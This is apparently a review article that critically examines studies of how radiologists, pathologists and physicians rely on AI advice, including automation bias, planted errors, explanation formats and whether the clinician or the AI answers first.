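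Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one kind of image and one system. Dividing cases this way also requires knowing in advance which ones the AI handles better.

The results contradict those from mammography less directly than they seem to. Even an ideal Bayesian reader does worse on cases where the advice is wrong. In the example, the correct update from 30% to 72% takes the reader further from the truth if the patient is healthy. A fall in accuracy when the AI is wrong therefore does not by itself show that readers trust it too much. Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided ratings, so they could not compare this fall with the gains from correct advice.

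### Which radiologists benefit

AI advice can help some radiologists and harm others even when its average effect is zero. Yu and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a follow-up that covered 140 radiologists according to Ramesh and colleagues. They found that the effect varied widely between radiologists. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools predicted it poorly. Radiologists who were less accurate unaided did not consistently benefit more.

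This complicates matters for hospitals that hope to give AI only to their junior staff. It may still be compatible with the mammography experiment, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, because a reader who resists wrong advice may also resist right advice. A junior radiologist who follows the AI readily gains more from its correct answers and loses more from its mistakes, so the net benefit can be much the same as a senior colleague's. Yu and colleagues also had a far larger sample than the five very experienced readers in the mammography experiment.

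### Tumour cells, anchoring and a ten-second countdown

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. If there are too few, a genetic test may miss a mutation that would change the patient's treatment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. The participants first worked unaided, then judged the same images with AI two weeks later. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

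The AI was a neural network that detected and counted cells. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images but took many of the test images from other collections, including one of bowel cancer. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. These were real errors, unlike the planted ones in the mammography experiment. To explain the AI's estimate, the screen also showed the cells it had detected and example images.

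The advice reduced the mean error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The AI's advice reduced the average error, but the results were less favourable on a measure closer to the clinical decision. Rosbach and colleagues also counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts started on the opposite side of that threshold from the AI and then moved to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 made the estimate correct and 38 made it wrong.

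Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 spoiled estimates divided by all 560. They note that earlier studies in other specialties found 6% to 11%. The 560 include estimates in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among those that wrong advice could have spoiled. However, no group repeated the task without AI. An expert who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice, so some of the changes in both directions are probably ordinary inconsistency.

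The experiment also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A common measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

An expert who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who copies it. It can't be calculated when the initial estimate equals the AI's, so Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the other two. The coefficients were 0.55 for the expert's initial estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

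Whether that is too much influence is debatable. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is rational to move about halfway toward advice that is well meant and independent, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. By that standard, the experts used the AI sensibly on average. The stronger evidence for bias is that the AI also shifted their estimates, though less, on images where it was less accurate than they were.

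The coefficient of 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence. The AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image, so the AI's estimate would help predict the expert's second estimate even if the expert had never seen it.

Under the countdown, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts seem to rely more on the AI when they are short of time. They did not make more threshold errors, with 19 spoiled estimates out of 280 in each condition. The spoiled estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4), but they were so few and varied so much that the difference could be chance. A countdown on each image is also a poor imitation of the time pressure pathologists face, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

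More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On an index from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it), those with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Experts who were more confident in their assisted answers relied on it more, but it is unclear which caused which. Seeing an AI estimate close to their own may have made them more confident.

### Lung pathology with a system that was rarely wrong

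Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested PulmoFoundation, a much more accurate system. It is a foundation model, trained on a large collection of unlabelled images and then adapted to particular tasks. Eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model, four weeks apart and in random order. The tasks included deciding whether tissue examined during surgery was malignant and identifying where a metastatic tumour had started.

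Accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without it, and all eight pathologists improved. The four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and the four senior ones 4.4. The median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds. Accuracy improved most on the harder tasks, such as finding the origin of a metastasis, where it rose from 78.4% to 90.1%.

Memory of the cases does not explain the improvement, because the effect was about the same when the researchers used only the first reading of each case, which compares pathologists who had AI with others who did not. It is less certain that other pathologists would gain as much. The 5,264 pairs of readings came from only eight pathologists, but the main analysis treated the pairs as separate units, so its narrow confidence interval understates the uncertainty from having so few readers. The system's developers also ran the trial.

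The published counts show how each pair of readings turned out, with the last row obtained by subtraction:

| Diagnosis without AI | Diagnosis with AI | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,327 |
| Wrong | Right | 477 |
| Right | Wrong | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 428 |

PulmoFoundation's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these (77.5%), which Guo and colleagues describe as adoption of the wrong label. That description overstates the AI's harm, because the pathologist had also been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93 readings and right in only 12.

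Those 12 readings are among the 32 that became less accurate. In nearly all of the other 20, the AI's prediction was right, so the pathologist cannot have been following an AI mistake. These losses are probably ordinary inconsistency between two readings weeks apart. The same inconsistency must also account for some of the 477 corrections, but there are far too many for it to explain the whole gain.

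The trial also shows that the errors of humans and AI can be far from independent. Unaided pathologists were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in at least 68% of the readings where the AI was wrong.

Pathologists lost more correct diagnoses through under-reliance than through over-reliance, the risk Guo and colleagues warn about. PulmoFoundation's predictions were right in 97.7% of readings, six percentage points more often than the pathologists who used it. In roughly 350 readings, the pathologist's final answer was wrong although the model's prediction was right. This figure is approximate because the published counts imply slightly lower accuracies than the headline ones. If the unaided reading counts as the initial answer, the pathologists' RAIR was about 57%, slightly below the 64% of the physicians who used CORA. Their RSR was at most 68%, but the published counts do not allow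 an exact figure.

### Why the harm rates differ so much

Wrong advice spoiled a correct answer in 6.8% of the assisted tumour-cell estimates and in 0.2% of the assisted lung diagnoses, a thirtyfold difference. The pathologists in the lung trial need not have been thirty times as vigilant. The rate is the product of three quantities:

Harm rate = share of readings with wrong advice × share of those in which the clinician would be right unaided × share of those in which the clinician gives way

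The studies differ most in the share of readings with wrong advice. It was 2.3% in the lung trial, was set at 30% by the researchers in the mammography experiment, and may have been as high as about half in the tumour-cell experiment. The gap between the lung and tumour-cell shares could alone account for a twentyfold difference.

A system with a low error rate at one hospital may make more errors at another. PulmoFoundation's developers used data from the hospital where they ran the trial. On a related task, telling benign from malignant biopsies, the system scored 0.970 there and 0.916 at another hospital, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the system's prediction was wrong, it turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one in 12 of 120 readings (10%). If the system were wrong in 10% of cases elsewhere and pathologists behaved the same way, the share of all readings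 harmed in this way would rise from 0.2% to 1%.

Wrong advice can only spoil answers that readers would otherwise get right, so its potential harm depends on the choice of cases. PulmoFoundation mostly failed on cases that the pathologists also got wrong. Planted errors need not follow this pattern, because researchers can attach a wrong suggestion to an image that most radiologists would read correctly. Real errors can also fall on such cases if unfamiliar staining or tissue leads to mistakes by the software but not the pathologist. Planted errors may sometimes do less harm than real ones, because a suggestion that is absurd for the image is easy to reject.

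The form of the advice affects whether clinicians follow it and what counts as harm. A reader can accept or reject a category but can move part of the way towards a number. Suppose an expert correctly estimates that a sample has 20% tumour cells, then moves halfway towards an AI estimate of 60%. The revised estimate is 40%, which is an error because it is above the 25% threshold. If the AI's estimate is 28%, moving halfway gives 24%, which is not an error. The expert gives the AI's estimate equal weight in both cases, but only the first adds to the automation bias rate.

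The score beside an AI mark can also affect how readers interpret the mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case in which six of ten readers wrongly marked an area as suspicious without AI. Only two did so with AI, although the software had put three marks on the images. The marks' low scores of 35%, 35% and 10% may have reassured the readers. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, and low scores could be just as reassuring when a cancer is present. Software can also mislead readers by marking nothing. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

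## Randomised trials of language models on written cases

To test advice from language models, researchers give physicians vignettes (written patient cases) and have experts score the answers against a list of points. A doctor's written plan for a complicated patient is harder to mark than a mammogram rating, which they can check against a known diagnosis. Several plans may be reasonable, and each has many parts. Some experiments use video instead, as Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) did for patients with chest pain in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*.

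### How a vignette trial works

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Later trials have used much of the same design.

The researchers took six cases, all from real patients, from a collection of 105 that an earlier study had used to test diagnostic software. The cases have never been released publicly, so they should not be in GPT-4's training data. The researchers also reworded phrases that would give the answer away, for example changing "livedo reticularis" to a purple, red, lacy rash.

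The researchers then randomised 50 US physicians, 24 of whom were still in training. Half could use only their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, while the other half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. All had one hour to complete as many of the six cases as they could and were told to prioritise quality. The median physician finished five. The shared time limit kept either group from doing better just by working longer, although physicians could still spend more of the hour on each case.

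For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Each possible diagnosis earned one point if it was plausible, up to two more for the findings in its favour and up to two for the findings against it. The final diagnosis earned two points, or one if it was only plausible or not specific enough. The findings therefore accounted for more than half of the points, and the final diagnosis for only about a tenth.

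Two physicians scored each answer independently, without knowing which group it came from, and discussed it if their scores differed by more than 10%. Blinding the graders keeps their opinions of AI from affecting the scores, as long as they can't recognise a language model's prose. Agreement between graders was 0.66, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Diagnosis with GPT-4

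The difference of two percentage points between the groups is less than half a point on the rubric. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 percentage points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. Goh and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of eight percentage points, so it could easily have missed a benefit of three or four. Physicians with GPT-4 were 82 seconds faster per case after statistical adjustment, and their odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high, but either result could be due to chance.

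GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers ran it three times on each of the six cases, so this figure is based on only 18 answers. The confidence interval for its lead over physicians who did not have it is also wide (2 to 30 points). It would be more useful to know why physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than it did.

### Why the physicians did not match the model

For the runs in which GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers wrote a prompt and revised it repeatedly, following published advice on prompting. They gave GPT-4 the whole case with all the questions. The physicians had no training in prompting, and 16 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group used language models less than once a month or had never used one. A blog post, *Diagnosis* (2024), quotes a New York Times report that only a fraction of the doctors realised they could paste in the entire case and ask for a complete answer.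 If that is right, most of them never saw advice as good as the answers that scored 92%, so the gap between their scores and GPT-4's score alone is weak evidence that they rejected good advice.

Physicians who used language models at least monthly scored five points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the others showed no gain. Prompting skill may explain the difference, but the groups were small and the confidence interval for the five-point gain runs from −7 to 16.

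The rubric probably favoured the model too. A physician who has recognised the disease may see little reason to write out the evidence against two diagnoses they have already dismissed, especially with four more cases to finish, whereas a language model can fill in every box in seconds. The rubric also gave points for sound reasoning about an incorrect diagnosis. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore reflect more complete answers, and a 16-point gap in the total score does not necessarily mean an equal gap in correct diagnoses.

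According to the New York Times report, doctors also tended to stick with their own diagnosis when the chatbot disagreed, which would be under-reliance. But Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, so they remain hypotheses. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial prompted by the same puzzle, tested AI as a first or second opinion.

### Management decisions with GPT-4

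Decisions about how to manage a patient's care often have no single right answer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians an hour to work through five cases involving such decisions, again with or without GPT-4. The physicians saw each case in stages and could not change earlier answers. Five experts agreed on a rubric for each case after several rounds of revision.

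The supplement to the published paper reproduces one case, worth 23 points. A 72-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure has emergency gallbladder surgery. Afterwards she develops short episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke, and on the fourth day an episode lasts two hours. One question is whether to start a full-dose blood thinner. Answering yes, considering the patient's preferences and naming a standard stroke-risk score earn two points each, and up to three further factors earn one point each.

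One physician who wrote long answers to this case scored 21, while another who wrote short ones scored 8. The second physician would not have started the drug, because of the recent surgery and the length of the episodes, and would have arranged a heart monitor and a cardiology visit. The physician lost only two points for that decision, and lost most of the other 13 by not writing down considerations on the panel's list.

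GPT-4's own answer gave no firm recommendation for or against the drug, citing the need for more information about the patient. It also referred to stage II chronic kidney disease, which the case does not mention. The rubric had no penalty for incorrect statements.

Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The scores look low because the panels gave points for every reasonable item, and nobody was likely to list them all. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case than those without it.

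The published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, examines whether physicians using GPT-4 scored higher simply because they wrote more. Longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. The benefit of GPT-4 fell to 3.7 points after adjustment for length, and to 3.3 points (0.4 to 6.1) after adjustment for both length and time. Adjusting for length may correct for too much, because GPT-4 may have made answers longer by reminding physicians of things they would otherwise have left out.

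There is little sign that the higher scores meant safer plans. Reviewers saw a high likelihood of harm in 4.2% of the answers given with GPT-4 and 2.9% of those given without it, and a medium likelihood in 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively. They judged the possible harm severe in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

Chance may explain why GPT-4 appeared to help with management but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that the tasks, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians used the model might explain the contrast. However, the two estimates are only 4.5 points apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance with confidence intervals this wide. Within the management trial, the gain was larger on questions about diagnosis (12.1 points) than on management decisions (6.1 points).

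### Planted errors and physicians trained in AI

In the trials by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4's answers depended on what each physician typed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026) describes a trial in which Qazi and colleagues controlled the advice instead. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included writing prompts and evaluating a model's output. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

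Blinded graders used a rubric much like the one in the diagnosis trial. Physicians who received the planted errors averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. The adjusted difference in the preprint was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases with the planted errors and 90.5% without them.

The comparison group also received AI advice, all of it error-free. The trial therefore measures how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice. It cannot show whether they would have done better without ChatGPT-4o, because nobody worked without it.

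A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the vignettes were equally difficult and that both groups did equally well when the advice was right. The physicians with planted errors must then have averaged about 62% on the three flawed vignettes, since 73.3% is halfway between 61.7% and 84.9%. How much of that 23-point drop counts as harm depends on what they would have scored unaided:

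| Assumed unaided score | Effect of right advice | Effect of wrong advice | Overall effect when half the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +24.9 points | +1.7 points | +13.3 points |
| 70% | +14.9 points | −8.3 points | +3.3 points |
| 80% | +4.9 points | −18.3 points | −6.7 points |

Every row fits the published averages. If the physicians would have scored 70% alone, most of the drop came from losing the help of correct advice, and even a system that was wrong half the time would have raised their scores slightly. If they would have scored 80% alone, the wrong advice caused most of the drop.

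On the same assumptions, the physicians still chose the correct diagnosis in more than half of the flawed vignettes. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice from a language model can mislead physicians who have learned to question it, but not that they usually accept it. It also does not show that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), set out to measure the extent of automation bias. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce it.

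### Specialist questions with a 2026 model

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about a much newer model. Its 2026 version includes a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians in the US, who worked on cases drawn from electronic consultations at Stanford. In these consultations, primary care doctors write to specialists for advice about patients. The researchers chose 100 cases from ten specialties and altered details to protect the patients' identities.

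Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two in each of three conditions. In one, they could use the internet and medical references but no AI. In another, they had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring model on these cases when the study took place in April 2026. In the third, they could use anything they liked, including commercial AI tools for clinicians. The order of the conditions varied between physicians.

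Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, had rated thousands of possible actions in advance on a scale from 1 to 9. Actions rated 7 or higher belonged in the plan and those rated 3 or lower did not. Unlike the rubric in the management trial, this one penalised bad recommendations. The score combines two quantities:

Precision = share of the recommended actions that the experts considered appropriate

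Recall = share of the appropriate actions that the plan included

F1 score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A plan with a precision of 80% and a recall of 40% scores 53%, below the simple average of 60%, so a physician cannot score well by recommending only the few safest actions. The researchers also weighted actions by potential harm, so one severe error counts as much as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones.

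Language models did the grading. On a sample of 1,410 judgements, their agreement with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between the physicians themselves.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one without it. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. Some physicians did not use the AI even when they had it. The gap between those who used it and those who did not was wider than the gap between the assigned conditions, again in favour of AI use. This comparison is weaker evidence because physicians who choose to use the AI may differ in skill from those who don't, and the cases may differ too.

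The chat records cover 222 cases in which a physician sent GPT-5.4 at least one message. Physicians sent an average of 1.8 messages, and those who sent more did not score higher. They often left GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added every recommendation it gave them, including the bad ones, they would have achieved complementarity, outscoring both their own plans and GPT-5.4's answers in those chats.

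This is better evidence of under-reliance than the diagnosis trial provides, because the advice had appeared on the physician's screen. It also weakens the explanation that physicians prompt badly. The missed potential may still be smaller than it looks. The benchmark for the combined plan was GPT-5.4 as physicians had used it, often with a brief question, rather than with the researchers' prompt, which asked for a complete plan. Some physicians may also have left out a recommendation because they took it for granted or thought it could wait.

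### Harms of omission

In this study, a harm of omission means leaving out an appropriate action. The term is broader than "omission error" because it includes omissions in which the AI played no part. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools without physicians, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

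An omission can be harder to catch than a false statement. If a model recommends a dangerous drug, the physician can see the drug's name and object. But an answer that leaves out an urgent blood test may still read well, and the physician has to think of the test independently. A physician who treats the answer as complete will make an omission error.

The number of omissions depends partly on how strictly the grader reads the plan. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions concerned counselling and follow-up, and a family doctor might arrange a return visit without writing it down. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the harm rates as indicators for these cases, not as estimates of how often patients come to harm.

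### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Physicians who use the same system every day might learn when not to trust it. Vignette trials rarely test this, because physicians don't find out what happened to the patient. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians in which they did find out.

The patients and the treatment were fictitious. An AI system labelled each patient as either highly sensitive to the treatment or not very sensitive, and the physician decided whether to give it. The labels were wrong because the treatment had the same effect in both groups, and the physicians could have learned this from the feedback they received over a series of patients. The treatment was moderately effective in the first experiment and had no effect in the second.

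The physicians trusted the labels in both experiments and failed to use the outcomes to correct them. In the second experiment, they did not realise that the treatment had no effect.

One possible reason is that such feedback is easy to misread. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients recover whether or not they receive a drug. A doctor who gives it to 90 patients and withholds it from 10 will see about 54 recoveries after treatment and 6 without it. The drug can look effective unless the doctor compares the two rates, which are both 60%. A label that encourages treatment makes the problem worse, because it leaves fewer untreated patients for comparison. (The numbers are invented, and the experiments do not establish that this is what misled the physicians.)

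In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, a physician could catch a planted error by comparing the recommendation with the facts of the case and their own medical knowledge. In this study the drug was fictitious, so physicians had no knowledge of it to check the AI's labels against, and it made sense to start from those labels. Their mistake was to keep relying on them as the evidence accumulated. In practice, a doctor may know much more about the drug, and colleagues or hospital audits may detect a pattern that an individual doctor would miss. But real outcomes also arrive later, mixed with the effects of other treatments, and the doctor who made the decision never learns of many of them.

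### What written cases leave out

A vignette is written after someone has taken the patient's history and decided which details matter. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians had curated and summarised the trial's cases, so the scores do not measure skill in interviewing patients or collecting data. A doctor who never asks about a recent trip abroad will give the language model a misleading case, and its advice may be wrong as a result. Conversely, a model might suggest a question that the doctor had forgotten to ask, but a trial that uses finished vignettes cannot measure this benefit.

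Real records are also incomplete and full of irrelevant details. The consultations in *First, do NOHARM* resemble real records more than most vignettes do, but the researchers added clarifying information, and physicians could not look through the patient's chart. When the researchers changed details that should not have affected the recommendations, every model's performance declined. A physician who summarises a long record for a chatbot may introduce many such details.

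Participants in the GPT-4 trials worked in supervised sessions with about ten minutes per case. Nobody called them away to another patient, and they could read the model's full answer. On a ward, interruptions might lead a busy doctor to accept advice without checking it or to skip the AI, so it's hard to predict whether over-reliance would be more or less common there.

Physicians can be less careful with vignettes than they would be at work because no patient suffers from their mistakes, although radiologists in the experiment by Evans and colleagues missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in their ordinary practice. Extra tests also have no consequences in a written case. The rubric in the management trial did not penalise unnecessary ones, and the specialists in *First, do NOHARM* rated medical harm to the patient but not cost. In a clinic, following a long list of suggestions from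 a language model takes up appointments and laboratory time, and an unnecessary test can reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to further tests.

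## Experiments that change how the advice is presented

Telling clinicians that AI makes mistakes does not reliably stop them from following its wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, errors planted in the advice lowered the scores of physicians who had completed a course on evaluating a model's output. Other researchers have tried changing the advice, its timing or the clinician's role. Evaluating these changes requires measuring how often clinicians reject correct advice as well as how often they follow wrong advice.

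### Heat maps and a biased model

An explanation might help a clinician notice that a system reached its answer for a bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a trial published in JAMA. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was responsible. A patient could have more than one of these.

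Each clinician judged two cases unaided and six with scores from an AI model that read the chest X-ray. Three of the six used a standard model, and the other three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the score. A map that highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis could expose the bias.

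Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows (in percentage points):

| | Scores only | Scores with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful effect, but clinicians who saw biased scores with heat maps still did much worse than they had alone. One likely reason is that a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the model's score but not how they affected it, so a map centred on the lungs can accompany a right score or a wrong one.

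### Explanations written by a language model

Language models can explain their advice in sentences, which a clinician can check against the case. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomised 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4 advice written in one of three ways (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The experiment took place in late 2025, but the GPT-4 version dated from early 2024.

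One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw a differential diagnosis listing five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short comment. The third saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought). The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% CI) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
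|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (top item) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues counted sound and faulty explanations separately.

They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise when the model is wrong. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis rejected wrong ones about as often as those who saw the full reasoning. Much of the reasoning's advantage over the bare diagnosis must therefore have come from something other than helping radiologists recognise the model's errors.

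Part of the step-by-step format's advantage came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, so its diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the bare diagnosis and 13 for the top item on the list. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for these differences, but it had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison drops the cases where the advice made the most difference. That is a fair point, but those are also the cases where it is hardest to separate the effect of better advice from that of better presentation.

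The results for faulty explanations cast further doubt on the proposed mechanism. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it in 94.0% of cases with a faulty explanation and 90.8% with a sound one. If they had been checking the reasoning, the errors should have made them more suspicious. They may instead have recognised the diagnosis from the image and paid little attention to the text.

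The harm from the list is easier to believe, because it goes against the usual advice to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. Text length doesn't explain the difference, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers 189. In three of the seven cases where the top item was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list, so having the right answer on the screen did not guarantee that radiologists would choose it.

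The lists and the step-by-step answers were also wrong for partly different sets of patients, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others. No radiologist gave an unaided answer first, so some of those counted as following a wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake alone.

Step-by-step reasoning takes longer to read because it is three times as long as the bare answer. It can also give a false impression of how the model works, because the written steps may not match the process that produced the diagnosis. Citations can mislead too. In the CORA experiment, physicians took a passage that seemed to support the answer as a sign that the answer was right.

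### Who answers first

Another possible remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who did so were less influenced by the AI's output, whether it was right or wrong. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model both ways, with physicians answering either before or after they saw its output. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked on the six diagnostic cases from Goh and colleagues' earlier GPT-4 trial, with the same scoring rubric.

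The system was GPT-4 with long instructions the researchers had written for collaborative diagnosis. In the first-opinion group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the second-opinion group, 43 physicians answered using their usual resources, pasted in the case and their answers, and could then revise those answers.

Average scores were 85% with AI as a first opinion, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 75% with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so neither order achieved complementarity. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points.

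The order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. On these, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This does not show that seeing the AI first is safer. GPT-4 did well on these cases and the experiment included no planted errors, so a format that made physicians defer to it more would have raised their scores. With a less accurate system, the same deference could lower them.

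Second-opinion cases, in which physicians answered first, took 57 seconds longer on average, though this difference could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds.

### What the AI-written synthesis added

After the physician and GPT-4 had both analysed a case, GPT-4 could combine their analyses in a table. It listed each candidate diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the AI or both), and the evidence for and against it. The physician could then question the chatbot about anything in the table. Such a table shows physicians diagnoses they missed but the AI proposed, and test results they overlooked that contradict the diagnosis they favour.

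Everett and colleagues credit this collaborative design with the gain, since ordinary access to GPT-4 had raised scores by only two points in the earlier trial. They argue that a better model can't be the reason, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, with medians of 89.5% and 92%.

The trial had no group with an ordinary chatbot, however, so the argument depends on comparing two studies that differed in several ways. In the later trial, a facilitator demonstrated how to paste in the whole case, a step that many physicians in the earlier trial reportedly missed. Only 8% of the physicians in the later trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 between the trials, and the instructions asked it for five diagnoses and seven next steps, more than the physicians had to give. Any of these differences could have raised scores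 even without a synthesis.

Results within the trial also give little reason to single out the synthesis. The second-opinion group was meant to see it immediately after the AI's analysis, but the first-opinion group, for whom it was optional, scored at least as high. GPT-4 also failed to display the synthesis in 10% of the second-opinion cases. Isolating its effect would require giving two groups the same model, demonstration and pasted case, and showing the synthesis to only one.

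The 75% baseline also has a weakness, because it came from the second-opinion group's own initial answers and no group reconsidered its answers without AI. Reconsidering alone may therefore explain part of the gain, and some of the 52 cases in which the score for actionable decisions rose and the 12 in which it fell.

### When the AI anchors on the clinician

Having physicians answer first protects them from anchoring on the AI, but a language model can anchor on the physician's answer if it is given that answer. Everett and colleagues checked this in 58 cases, half from each group. When GPT-4 was given a physician's three initial diagnoses, its own list included all of them in 48% of cases. When it was not given them, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case in only 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

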